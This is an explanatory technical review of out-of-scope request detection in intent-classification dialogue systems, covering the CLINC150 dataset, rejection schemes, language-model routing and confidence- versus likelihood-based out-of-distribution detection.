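A task-oriented dialogue system performs services, such as moving money or booking a table, for people who ask in ordinary language. A classifier assigns each message one intent from the schema, and the rest of the system acts on that intent, for example by looking up a balance. When no intent fits, the system's reply depends on whether the classifier detects this. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) illustrates both outcomes with a personal finance assistant. In one exchange, the assistant mistakes an out-of-scope request for a supported one and gives an unrelated answer. In another, it recognises the request as out of scope and gives a *fallback reply*, a standard response to requests it cannot serve.

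An unrelated answer is usually just annoying, but a wrong action, such as an unwanted money transfer, can do real damage. A fallback reply avoids both, and developers can read the messages that triggered it when deciding which services to add.

Most public datasets of the time had an intent for every request, so researchers could not use them to test whether a system fell back when it should. Larson and colleagues, who worked at the dialogue company Clinc, built a dataset for this purpose, which researchers usually call CLINC150.

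### Collecting requests that fit no intent

CLINC150 has 22,500 in-scope requests and 1,200 out-of-scope requests. The in-scope requests cover 150 intents in 10 domains, such as banking, travel and cooking. To choose the intents, the researchers asked crowdworkers what they would say to an AI assistant on various topics, then grouped the answers. Crowdworkers then rephrased requests or responded to scenarios until each intent had 150 requests: 100 for training, 20 for validation (tuning the system) and 30 for testing. The researchers chose 100 training requests per intent because a team with a limited budget could collect that many.

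Crowdworkers wrote some of the out-of-scope requests by mistake, when they were trying to write a request for one of the intents. The others came from prompts about topics that the researchers found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four requests from any one prompt. Because the crowdsourcing tasks were the same for both, the out-of-scope requests read like the in-scope ones. For example, "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is in scope, but "create a contact labeled mom" is not.

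Only about 69% of the requests that crowdworkers wrote for the out-of-scope prompts were actually out of scope. This is probably because the 150 intents include so many everyday requests that people who don't know the list often ask for something on it by accident. Somebody who knew the list had to check every request. A developer who wants out-of-scope training data for a new product has to do the same, and has to repeat the check whenever the list of services changes.

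Earlier experiments had avoided this work by borrowing text from another dataset, or by removing some classes from the training data and treating them as unknown. Larson and colleagues objected that the resulting unknown examples fall into a few coherent classes that differ substantially from the supported ones, whereas real users make many kinds of requests, many of which are close to what the system offers.

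### Three ways to reject a request

The researchers compared three schemes. In the first, "out of scope" is a 151st intent with its own training examples. The second uses a confidence threshold, which they set to give the best validation score across all intents, including "out of scope". The third uses two classifiers in sequence: one decides whether a request is in scope, and the other assigns an intent to requests that are in scope.

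The table shows the results for BERT, the pretrained language model that had also done well on SQuAD 2.0. BERT was the most accurate of the seven systems on in-scope requests.

| Scheme | Out-of-scope requests in training | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Confidence threshold | none | 96.2% | 52.3% |
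| Separate classifier, trained on a sample of in-scope requests | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Separate classifier, with Wikipedia sentences added | 250 | 96.0% | 40.4% |

Of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests in the test set, BERT with an extra class trained on 100 examples missed 597, treating each as a request for some supported service. With a threshold instead of the extra class, it missed 477. Rasa, a platform for building assistants, had the study's best recall, 66.0%, using an extra class trained on 250 out-of-scope examples. It missed 340 requests, and its in-scope accuracy of 90.9% was lower than BERT's.

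The extra "out of scope" class had 100 training examples, only as many as a single ordinary intent such as "tell a joke". Adding 150 more out-of-scope examples helped every system. Removing half of the in-scope examples also helped most systems, because the "out of scope" class then made up a larger share of the training data.

Some thresholds were unreliable when in-scope data was scarce. With a threshold, Rasa's recall fell from 31.2% to 1.0% when the number of in-scope examples was halved, while BERT's stayed above 50% in every condition.

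The separate classifier had 15,000 in-scope training examples and only 250 out-of-scope ones. The researchers tried to correct the imbalance by using only 1,000 of the in-scope requests, but this lowered accuracy on supported services. They also tried adding 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as out-of-scope examples, but BERT's recall was then only 40.4%. Wikipedia sentences don't look much like requests, so a classifier can probably learn to reject them by their style, which doesn't help it reject out-of-scope requests such as "create a contact labeled mom".

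### When out-of-scope requests are rare

Larson and colleagues measured recall rather than precision because they considered missing an out-of-scope request worse than giving an unnecessary fallback reply, after which the user can at least try again. This priority is sensible, but the number of unnecessary fallbacks depends heavily on how many out-of-scope requests arrive.

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on CLINC150 with 250 out-of-scope examples. RoBERTa correctly rejected 581 of the 1,000 out-of-scope requests, a recall of 58.1%, which is about the same as BERT's 59.2% in 2019 with the same amount of data. Its F1 score was 73.0%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, so precision was about 98%, which means that RoBERTa wrongly rejected only about 11 of the 4,500 supported requests.

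Out-of-scope requests make up 18% of that test set. If they make up a share $\pi$ of real traffic, and the system wrongly rejects a share $f$ of supported requests, then

$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi) f}$$

If only 1% of messages were out of scope, RoBERTa would correctly reject 58 of every 10,000 messages and wrongly reject about 24, so its precision would be around 70%. Nearly a third of the same classifier's fallback replies would then go to people the system could have helped. Precision would fall much further for a detector that wrongly rejects more supported requests, as it does for a language model in the same experiment.

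### Training on invented requests

Some researchers make up out-of-scope requests instead of collecting them. Zheng and colleagues, who described the Bluetooth example, generate artificial requests and train the classifier to be unsure about them. Their training objective has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[H\big(p(y \mid \hat{x})\big)\right]$$

The first part, $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$, is the usual penalty for misclassifying supported requests. In the second part, $H$ is the entropy of the classifier's probabilities for a generated request $\hat{x}$. Entropy is highest when every intent gets the same probability, so training pushes the classifier towards low confidence on such requests. The weight $\alpha$ is 1. After training, the system uses an ordinary confidence threshold to reject requests.

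The generated requests should resemble supported ones without belonging to any intent. To produce them, Zheng and colleagues first train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a request into a list of numbers and reconstructs the request from it. A generator then learns to turn random noise into similar lists, while a second network learns to distinguish them from lists made from real requests. The generator also learns to produce sentences that a classifier cannot confidently assign to any intent. Two of the sentences generated for CLINC150 are "What meetings can I schedule there" and "Please obtain French".

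The researchers compared classifiers at the threshold that accepts 95% of supported requests. On CLINC150, an ordinary classifier wrongly accepted 39.7% of out-of-scope requests, and one trained with generated requests accepted 25.0%. That training also raised accuracy on supported requests slightly, from 92.6% to 93.3%. But ODIN, a method that adjusts the scores of an already trained classifier, wrongly accepted only 26.0% of out-of-scope requests without using generated requests.

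The results on data from Samsung's assistant Bixby varied more. On chitchat and nonsense, generated requests cut the share wrongly accepted from 52.3% to 7.7%. On requests for held-back intents, which resemble supported ones, the share fell only from 77.8% to 76.2%. The small drop is disappointing because the method was meant to generate requests that closely resemble supported ones. Many of the generated sentences are garbled mixtures of supported phrases, and a classifier that has learned to reject those may still accept a well-formed unsupported request, such as one to turn on the Bluetooth.

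Adding unlabelled messages from user logs to the autoencoder's training data helped somewhat more, lowering the error on held-back intents to 71.7%. Training the classifier itself to be unsure about the logged messages gave an AUROC of 33.7%, well below chance. The logs presumably contained many supported requests, so the classifier learned to be unsure about those too.

In *Contextual Out-of-Domain Utterance Handling with Counterfeit Data Augmentation*, Lee and Shalyminov (2019) work with whole dialogues. They insert counterfeit turns before randomly chosen turns in the training dialogues. Each counterfeit turn pairs something the user said elsewhere in the same dialogue with the fallback reply as the correct response. The inserted sentence is an ordinary supported request in the wrong place, so the system learns to check whether a message fits the conversation.

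The system also receives a score for how badly an autoencoder trained on supported requests reconstructs the message. For counterfeit turns, the researchers replace it with a random number above the highest score in the training data, since unfamiliar messages should be hard to reconstruct.

They tested the method on dialogues about finding restaurants, reserving tables and buying film tickets, into which they inserted real requests from other datasets about travel, calendars and buses. In the restaurant-finding dialogues, a standard system chose the right action 53.4% of the time without the insertions and 42.0% with them. A system trained on counterfeit turns scored 53.6% and 55.0%, respectively. Its F1 score for detecting out-of-scope requests was 73.4%, compared with 48.7% for a simple threshold on the autoencoder's score. Even the best threshold, chosen using the test data, reached only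 63.9%. Requests about buses are very different from requests about restaurants, however, so these results don't show how the method would handle requests close to the supported ones.

In the researchers' sample dialogue, a user asks the restaurant system for the time of the next bus, and it gives a fallback reply, "Sorry I didn't catch that. Could you please repeat?" The user then asks for the nearest grocery store and gets the same reply. The researchers' program assembled the user's side of this exchange, so it isn't evidence of how people behave. But the reply is better suited to a misheard request than to an unsupported one, which repeating cannot help. It would help to tell the user that the system only finds restaurants.

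### Supported requests in unfamiliar words

A system trained to reject unfamiliar messages may also reject supported requests because their wording is unfamiliar. It may treat a background shift as a semantic one, in the terms of the first section. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022) tested for this in *Benchmarking the Covariate Shift Robustness of Open-world Intent Classification Approaches* by matching intents across several public datasets.

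One study trained classifiers on 14 intents from CLINC150 and tested them twice, each time with 420 supported requests and CLINC150's 1,000 out-of-scope ones. The supported requests came from CLINC150 in the first test and from other datasets in the second, which asked for the same services in different styles. A typical weather request in CLINC150 is "how does the weather feel", while another dataset has "should i take my raincoat with me now".

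All seven methods did much worse on the second test. One of the best methods rejects requests far from the training examples, and its F1 score on supported intents fell from 92.1% to 71.9%. Of the two methods that train on artificial out-of-scope examples, one fell from 90.1% to 71.0%, much like the rest, and the other fell from 92.2% to 57.6%, the biggest drop. Artificial examples therefore don't always make a system reject too much, but a developer who tested only on CLINC150's own requests could easily have picked the system that handled unfamiliar wording worst.

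For example, the distance-based system misclassified only 2 of the 30 reworded requests for the date when it had to choose one of the 14 intents, but 24 when it could also reject requests. The classifier had identified the right intent for nearly all of these requests, but its confidence was too low to pass the threshold. In such cases, a fallback reply such as "Do you want to know today's date?" would work much better than a refusal.

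Systems trained on only five or ten examples per intent lost less between the two tests, and Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that they may be more robust. But their losses were smaller mostly because their scores were lower to begin with. With five examples per intent, the distance-based system scored 67.0% on the reworded requests, below the 71.9% it reached with full training. Khosla and Gangadharaiah also report, in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques* (2022), that thresholds chosen on validation data carry over poorly to test data, even for detectors with a high AUROC.

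### Language models as intent classifiers

A general language model can classify requests without any training examples, which is called *zero-shot* classification. The developer lists the intents in the prompt, adds an "out of scope" option and asks the model to choose. The model has already learned what the words mean, so it should cope better with requests that mention raincoats. But it also has to choose "out of scope" when nothing else on the list fits.

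In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) tried this on conversations among three or more people. One of their datasets contains conversations between visitors and a receptionist robot in a hospital, and has eight intents. They compared three open-weight language models with BERT, which they trained five times on ten examples per intent. They measured BERT's uncertainty by how much the five versions disagreed.

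They also combined the two approaches by *routing*, in which BERT classifies the messages on which its confidence is high and passes the others to the language model. In their own version, the language model receives only the most likely intents, which together account for 85% of BERT's probability. The counts below are derived from the scores, which imply a test set of 160 utterances, 27 of them out of scope.

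| System | Out-of-scope utterances recognised (of 27) | Supported utterances rejected (of 133) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23 | 63 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 7 | 5 |
| BERT, then DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 3 |
| BERT, then DeepSeek-R1 with a short list | 9 | 4 |

BERT rejected nearly half of the supported utterances, while the language models rejected hardly any utterances. Routing does little for out-of-scope detection here because BERT tends to have low confidence on out-of-scope utterances, which leaves the final decision to a model that almost always picks an intent. The short list seems to help, but the difference between six and nine utterances is tiny. On a larger dataset of dialogue from television shows, the short list raised DeepSeek-R1's out-of-scope F1 score only from 28.5% to 29.5%. BERT alone scored 49.4% on that dataset, and people scored 62.8%.

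On the hospital data, routing cut the average time per utterance from 4.0 seconds for Llama-3 to 2.2 seconds for the combination. BERT took 0.065 seconds, even with all five versions running.

Training the language model to answer "out of scope" when no intent fits makes a bigger difference. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) first run each message through DistilBERT, a small classifier that covers only the supported intents. If the classifier's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, they send the message to Llama 3.1-8B with descriptions of the three most likely intents. Llama picks one of the three or answers "out of scope".

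The researchers fine-tuned Llama without any real out-of-scope requests. They took a few supported requests per intent and used each one twice. In one copy, the list of intents came from the classifier, and the right answer was the request's own intent. In the other, the list contained three wrong intents, and the right answer was "out of scope". The second copy is out of scope because the list omits its intent, so the request's wording stays natural. This avoids the garbled sentences that Zheng and colleagues' generator produced.

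They tested the system on 6,492 real messages to a dialogue system that their company, Telepathy Labs, runs. When every message went to Llama, fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 40.3% to 69.8% and accuracy on supported requests from 76.8% to 85.6%. But out-of-scope precision stayed at about 51%, so roughly half of the fallback replies would have gone to people whose requests the system supported.

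Routing also limits recall. DistilBERT cannot label a message out of scope, so the system misses any out-of-scope message that doesn't reach Llama. On data from a fitness supplement retailer, between 70% and 96% of out-of-scope messages reached Llama, depending on the threshold. At the threshold that saves the most computation, recall could not have exceeded about 70%, however well Llama performed.

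Zaera and colleagues also used messages to a gaming company's chatbot. About 68% of those in the test data were out of scope, so such requests are not always rare. Their system recognised 74.8% of the out-of-scope messages and got 55.7% of the supported requests right. An earlier two-step method based on Mistral-7B recognised 95.0% but got only 41.1% of the supported requests right. With this mix of messages, the earlier method had the better overall F1 score, even though it got most of the supported requests wrong.

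### Recall on CLINC150 today, and what it costs

Language models have raised recall on CLINC150 considerably. Rodrigues and Vas gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the list of 150 intents and the option to answer "out of scope". It recognised 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests, against RoBERTa's 58.1%. The researchers gave it no training examples, but it may have seen the dataset, which has been public since 2019. But in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters, which averaged only 46.8% accuracy on CLINC150.

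Claude had higher recall but made more mistakes on supported requests. Its accuracy on these was 89.2%, compared with 96.0% for RoBERTa. Its F1 score implies that it wrongly rejected about 158 of the 4,500 supported requests, while RoBERTa rejected 11. The next table applies these error rates to 10,000 messages, of which 100 are out of scope.

| Outcome | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
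| Out-of-scope requests rejected | 58 | 86 |
| Out-of-scope requests accepted | 42 | 14 |
| Supported requests rejected | about 24 | about 350 |
| Supported requests given the wrong intent | about 370 | about 720 |

With so few out-of-scope requests, Claude's precision would be about 20%, and it would choose the wrong service more often overall than RoBERTa. It would make fewer wrong choices only if more than about 11% of messages were out of scope. The share is 18% in CLINC150's test set and was far higher at the gaming company, so a developer would need to estimate the share in their own traffic before choosing between the models. Rodrigues and Vas recommend a language model where handling out-of-scope requests is critical to safety, or a fast classifier with a language model behind it. The first recommendation is less convincing for a service where such requests are rare and choosing the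 wrong supported action is also dangerous.

Claude also took about 400 times as long as RoBERTa to respond, with a median of 981 milliseconds against 2.4. The researchers put the limit for comfortable conversation at half a second, and one in twenty of Claude's responses took longer than about 1.8 seconds. Claude cost $0.25 per 1,000 requests, which is a low price for a bank but less so for a free app with millions of users. RoBERTa has no fee per request, but somebody has to run it and collect its training data.

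Several groups have therefore tried to get high recall from small models. In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) pass each request through two existing encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a list of numbers. One encoder is general, and they adapted the other to the subject matter using unlabelled text. Only a small classifier on top, with about 1.5 million adjustable parameters, learns the intents. For out-of-scope examples, they blend the encoded versions of requests from two different intents and add real questions from SQuAD 2.0, which are unrelated to the assistant's services. The system rejects any request for which its highest probability is below 0.7.

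DROID's results on CLINC150 look better than Claude's, but they come from a different test. The researchers train on 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents and count the others as unknown, together with CLINC150's own out-of-scope requests. With 25% of the intents, DROID's F1 score on unknown requests was 98.6%, but four fifths of the test requests were then unknown, so a program that rejected everything would score 88.9%. The version with 75% of the intents is more informative. DROID scored 92.5% on its unknown requests, and the best of the twelve other methods scored 86.0%. Many of these requests still belong to whole intents that the researchers removed, and Larson and colleagues had criticised this kind of test as too tidy.

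*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) returns to using a separate in-or-out classifier. The classifier needs no out-of-scope examples for training, although the researchers use some to tune it. It uses a 22-million-parameter encoder and accepts a request only if the request falls near a cluster of supported ones. With 75% of the intents, it scored 87.1% on unknown requests, but the full system's F1 score on supported intents was only 66.3%, compared with over 85% for several older methods. The researchers attribute the low F1 score to the small models that assign intents to accepted requests, and suggest replacing them.

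Newer language models still often make mistakes when the right option may be missing. Marín (2026), in *ZeroPoint*, tested six models from the Claude 5.5 and GPT-6 families on 900 everyday requests and support tickets, each with four to nine options. Half of the cases had no right option. The models chose correctly, or correctly declined to choose, in 57% to 60% of cases, but differed much more in how often they made confident mistakes. When no option was right, the three Claude models picked one with a stated confidence of at least 90% in 1% to 2% of cases, compared with 23% to 26% for the three GPT models. A confidence threshold could therefore catch most of the Claude models' wrong choices but would miss many of the GPT models'.

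Marín's own model, ZeroPoint, runs on an ordinary processor in 42 milliseconds, whereas the hosted models took between 0.8 and 2.3 seconds. It was correct in 53.6% of cases. In training, 30% of its lists lacked the right option, much as in Zaera and colleagues' fine-tuning data. When Marín varied the design, including these lists mattered more than the mathematical form of the model. ZeroPoint is weakest when the list contains the right option, which it chose in only 43.8% of cases.

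Delay and cost may matter less to a developer whose list of services keeps changing. Rodrigues and Vas split CLINC150's intents into two imaginary apps with 75 each and trained RoBERTa on the first. It scored 96.8% on that app and 0% on the other, because it had no labels for the new intents. Claude received each app's list of intents in its prompt and scored about 94% on both. A company that adds a service every few weeks can edit a prompt in minutes, but it would have to collect new examples and retrain RoBERTa each time.

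## Detecting unseen classes by confidence or by likelihood

The thresholds used on CLINC150 apply to a classifier's confidence in its label. A developer could instead measure how unusual the message is, using a language model to estimate the likelihood of its words. Arora and colleagues compared the two approaches on 14 pairs of English datasets in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. In each pair, one dataset supplied the training data, and a detector had to distinguish new examples in that dataset from examples in the other. Confidence was better at detecting classes missing from the training data, and likelihood was usually better at detecting a change of style or source.

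### The two scores

For the first score, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify the training data, then took the highest probability that it gave to any class:

$$s_{\text{conf}}(x) = \max_k \, p(y = k \mid x)$$

For the second, they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on the same texts without their labels. GPT-2 gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. If the $T$ tokens of a text have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_T$, the score is their geometric mean:

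$$s_{\text{lik}}(x) = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T)^{1/T}$$

If a message has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the product is 0.001 and the score is its cube root, 0.1. The paper calls this score perplexity, but perplexity normally means the reciprocal, which would be 10 here. A low score in the paper's version marks an input as OOD, as low confidence does.

Taking the mean matters because the plain product shrinks with every token. Film reviews in the IMDB dataset are whole paragraphs, while those in SST-2 are a sentence or two. When Arora and colleagues trained on IMDB and used the plain product to detect SST-2, the AUROC was close to zero because the language model assigned nearly every short review a higher probability than the long ones it had trained on.

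### Why confidence ignores the background

Confidence depends on $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given the input. With the input split into semantic features $\phi_s$ and background features $\phi_b$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\begin{aligned} p(y \mid x) &\propto p(x \mid y)\, p(y) \\ &= p(\phi_b \mid y)\, p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(y) \\ &\propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(y) \end{aligned}$$

The background features have the same distribution under every label, so their factor is the same for every label and disappears when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. If polite wording is equally common in bookings and cancellations, for example, politeness can't make either label more likely. (The second line also needs the two sets of features to be independent within each label, which is slightly more than the paper's stated assumptions guarantee.)

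The likelihood $p(x)$ depends on both the background features and the few features that decide the label, so a change in either can affect it. But ordinary variation in the background also changes the score and can hide a change in those few features.

The researchers illustrated the difference with artificial data. In a two-dimensional version, each input has one semantic and one background coordinate. The two classes form clusters centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The best possible classifier gives the first class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2x_s})$, where $x_s$ is the semantic coordinate, so its output does not depend on the background coordinate. The table shows the two scores at four points.

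| Point (semantic, background) | Confidence | Likelihood relative to the first point |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the centre of a cluster | 88% | 1 |
| (1, 4), moved along the background axis | 88% | about 1/3,000 |
| (0, 0), halfway between the clusters | 50% | 1.07 |
| (4, 0), beyond one cluster | 99.97% | about 1/100 |

Moving a point along the background axis leaves confidence unchanged but makes the likelihood far lower. Halfway between the clusters, confidence is at its lowest, but the likelihood is slightly higher than at a cluster's centre because both clusters contribute to it.

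The last point lies far from both clusters on the semantic axis, yet the classifier assigns it a label with almost full confidence. Detection by confidence therefore works only if the unseen class falls between the known ones.

The full simulation had 200 features, 40 of which were semantic in the tests of semantic shift. Confidence and likelihood both detected new inputs almost perfectly when those inputs shared none of the training classes' semantic features, and both performed at chance when the inputs shared all of them. Between these extremes, confidence generally did better. Under a background shift, detection by confidence did not improve however large the shift was.

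The derivation describes ideal probabilities, but a trained network could still pick up some background features. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result: if all the training data comes from one domain, such as medical images, a network that keeps only the information it needs to predict the labels keeps nothing about the domain. Real networks don't compress their inputs that thoroughly. Even so, a classifier trained on medical images accepted 53% of pictures of handwritten digits at a threshold that accepted 95% of medical images.

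### Held-out topics and new sources

Arora and colleagues created semantic shifts in real text by withholding classes from training. They trained on the five most common categories of HuffPost news and tested on the other 36. With DBPedia, a set of texts from Wikipedia, they trained on four classes and tested on the other ten. For background shifts, they used different datasets for the same task, which was judging either whether a review is positive or whether one sentence implies another. The table gives the AUROC for six of the 14 pairs.

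| Training data | New data | Shift | Confidence | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 classes | News, 36 other classes | Semantic | 78.9% | 60.2% |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, 10 other classes | Semantic | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| SST-2 (films) | Yelp (businesses) | Background | 57.5% | 98.7% |
| IMDB (films) | Yelp (businesses) | Background | 67.1% | 77.9% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | MNLI (sentence pairs) | Background | 75.6% | 96.7% |
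| MNLI (sentence pairs) | RTE (sentence pairs) | Background | 76.5% | 68.0% |

Likelihood detected 11 of the 12 background shifts better than confidence did, and the exception is in the last row. It also did better on all 20 pairs of genres within MNLI, such as fiction and telephone conversations. In two further experiments that varied the size of the shift, likelihood improved as the researchers attached longer passages of unrelated text to SST-2 reviews, and confidence improved as they withheld more news categories.

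The evidence on semantic shifts is more limited because it comes from only two datasets. Confidence had a higher AUROC than likelihood but still wasn't good enough to use. At the threshold that flagged 95% of texts from the unseen DBPedia classes, likelihood wrongly flagged 78.3% of texts from the familiar classes, and confidence wrongly flagged even more. Which method does better on DBPedia therefore depends on the measure.

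A high AUROC may not be desirable for background shifts. The classifier trained on SST-2 labelled 94.4% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% on SST-2. A system that abstained on every Yelp review would have lost thousands of correct answers and prevented few errors. Confidence had an AUROC close to chance on this pair because the classifier was confident and usually right. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that adapting a model to the new domain may be a better response than detecting it.

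The same ambiguity affects a test by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained BART, another pretrained language model, on MNLI and set a threshold that accepted 95% of MNLI pairs. The same threshold accepted more than 95% of SNLI pairs, which they count as a failure. But SNLI uses the same three labels as MNLI, so a system that can label those pairs should accept them. The user needs to know whether the label is likely to be wrong, and some systems train a separate model to predict that.

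Text length might also explain part of likelihood's success. SST-2 reviews average 19 tokens and IMDB reviews 230. The geometric mean removes the most obvious effect of length, but later tokens in a long text have more context and may be easier to predict. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) reports a large effect of length on another kind of detector, which measures changes inside a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. One such detector had an AUROC of 91.9% on spam messages, but this fell to 53.0% when the spam and ordinary messages were of similar length, because the detector had mostly been measuring length.

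### Altered test sets

Arora and colleagues also tried datasets that other researchers had built to expose weaknesses in language models. Most consist of sentence pairs like those in MNLI, where the system must decide whether a premise implies a hypothesis. With MNLI as the training data, the AUROCs were as follows.

| Altered data | Confidence | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Templates with many shared words but no implication (HANS) | 55.0% | 98.3% |
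| "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 61.7% | 42.4% |
| "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 51.6% | 19.6% |
| Numerical reasoning | 75.8% | 27.5% |
| Premise and hypothesis that differ by an antonym | 55.3% | 4.5% |

Confidence fails to detect HANS pairs because the classifier relies on a spurious cue. In MNLI, a premise often implies a hypothesis that shares many of its words, so the classifier learns to rely on shared words. It therefore remains confident on a HANS-style pair such as the premise "The lawyer near the judge left" and the hypothesis "The judge left", which share words even though the premise doesn't imply the hypothesis. Likelihood detects these pairs easily, probably because the HANS templates produce sentences unlike those in MNLI.

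Likelihood is poor at detecting small changes. A short phrase added to the end of a hypothesis affects only a few of the tokens being averaged, and the likelihoods of the altered pairs largely overlap with those of ordinary pairs. Likelihood also failed to detect a single misspelled word in the premise, with an AUROC of 43.9%.

Repetition causes the worst results. Language models assign high probability to repeated text, so adding "and true is true" five times raises the mean probability. A pair that differs by one antonym is also repetitive, since most of the hypothesis copies the premise. The AUROC of 4.5% means the language model assigned the altered pair a higher probability than the ordinary one in more than 95% of comparisons. An attacker could use repetition to get unusual inputs past a likelihood detector.

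A more accurate language model would not necessarily improve detection. Li and colleagues point out that likelihood measures how common an input is in the training data, while detection depends on whether the input is more likely to come from somewhere else. In their example, ordinary data follows a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD data follows one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary data gives low likelihood to values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives lower likelihood to larger values and reaches about 92%. It does better only because the OOD data happens to lie above 0, which a developer would have to know in advance.

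### From topics to requests

Arora and colleagues name unanswerable questions and a request for meal vouchers as examples of semantic shift, but they tested neither. An unseen news category differs from the known ones in subject and usually in vocabulary, but an out-of-scope request such as "create a contact labeled mom" may differ from a supported one by only a word or two. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 read like any other questions, and crowdworkers deliberately made them resemble the passage. If a language model were given the passage first, the shared words might even make such a question more probable, as repetition does in the altered sentence pairs.

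Later research did test requests. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, compared confidence and likelihood on CLINC150 and other datasets, and added a third kind of score based on distance. A network such as RoBERTa turns a text into a list of numbers, $z$. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far $z$ is from the average $\mu_c$ of the nearest training class:

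$$d(x) = \min_c \,(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how ordinary inputs vary around their class averages, so a difference counts for less in directions where they vary a lot. The researchers calculated this distance once with RoBERTa as released and once after fine-tuning it to classify the training data.

The GNOME score combines two distances, one based on general features and the other on task-specific features. It is the mean of the two distances after each has been standardized by subtracting its average on ordinary validation data and dividing by its standard deviation. GNOME uses neither the classifier's confidence nor a language model's likelihood.

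The table shows the share of OOD inputs that each detector wrongly accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. A detector that guessed at random would accept 95% of them. The first column is a background shift, and the other three are semantic shifts.

| Score | SST-2, then IMDB | Unseen news classes | CLINC150 | ROSTD (requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90.5% | 72.2% | 19.1% | 51.2% |
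| Likelihood | 64.7% | 93.5% | 97.4% | 87.0% |
| Distance, fine-tuned | 91.3% | 58.2% | 12.3% | 1.1% |
| Distance, not fine-tuned | 0.0% | 90.1% | 73.3% | 31.3% |
| GNOME | 0.0% | 64.8% | 14.9% | 1.5% |

These results also favor confidence over likelihood, and they extend that finding to requests. On CLINC150, likelihood was slightly worse than guessing. But fine-tuned distance beat confidence on all three semantic shifts, so a developer who considered only Arora and colleagues' two scores would miss a better one. Confidence also looks stronger here than in Larson and colleagues' experiment, where a threshold gave BERT a recall of 52.3%. This is probably partly because they chose their threshold for overall accuracy, while the threshold here wrongly rejects 5% of supported requests.

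GNOME did somewhat worse than fine-tuned distance on these three semantic shifts but much better on the change from SST-2 to IMDB. Averaged over eight tests, it wrongly accepted 36.5% of OOD inputs, compared with 44.6% for the best earlier method. But after training on Wikipedia comments for a toxicity task, it wrongly accepted 85.9% of tweets.

The extra sensitivity may be unwelcome in an assistant with a fixed list of services. Khosla and Gangadharaiah's distance-based system already rejected many supported requests because of unfamiliar wording, and a detector designed to detect changes in wording would probably reject more. GNOME makes more sense where a change of source is itself a reason to involve a person, for example when a medical classifier starts receiving notes from a different kind of clinic.

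GNOME needs no OOD examples. A developer who has some could instead use them to train an extra class, but Li and colleagues found that this works only for inputs similar to those examples. They trained an image classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of an "other" class. It classified bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

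### Near perfect for a new domain

Uppaal and colleagues made the strongest case for not fine-tuning the pretrained model. They treated posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, as ordinary data and used distance scores from RoBERTa, without fine-tuning, to detect texts from seven other datasets. The AUROC was 100% to three decimal places for six of the seven and 99% for the other. For RTE, fine-tuned models wrongly accepted at least 24.8% of the sentence pairs at the usual threshold, while the model without fine-tuning accepted none.

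CLINC150 was one of the six datasets. That perfect score shows only that RoBERTa can tell a request to an assistant from a newsgroup post, not whether it can tell a supported request from an unsupported one.

When Uppaal and colleagues withheld news categories from training, RoBERTa without fine-tuning did worst. Its AUROC was 55.0% with Mahalanobis distance and 81.6% with distance to nearby training examples, compared with 87.7% and 92.5% for a fine-tuned model. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa groups all the news articles together, regardless of category. Fine-tuning separates the known categories and leaves many articles from unseen categories in the gaps between them.

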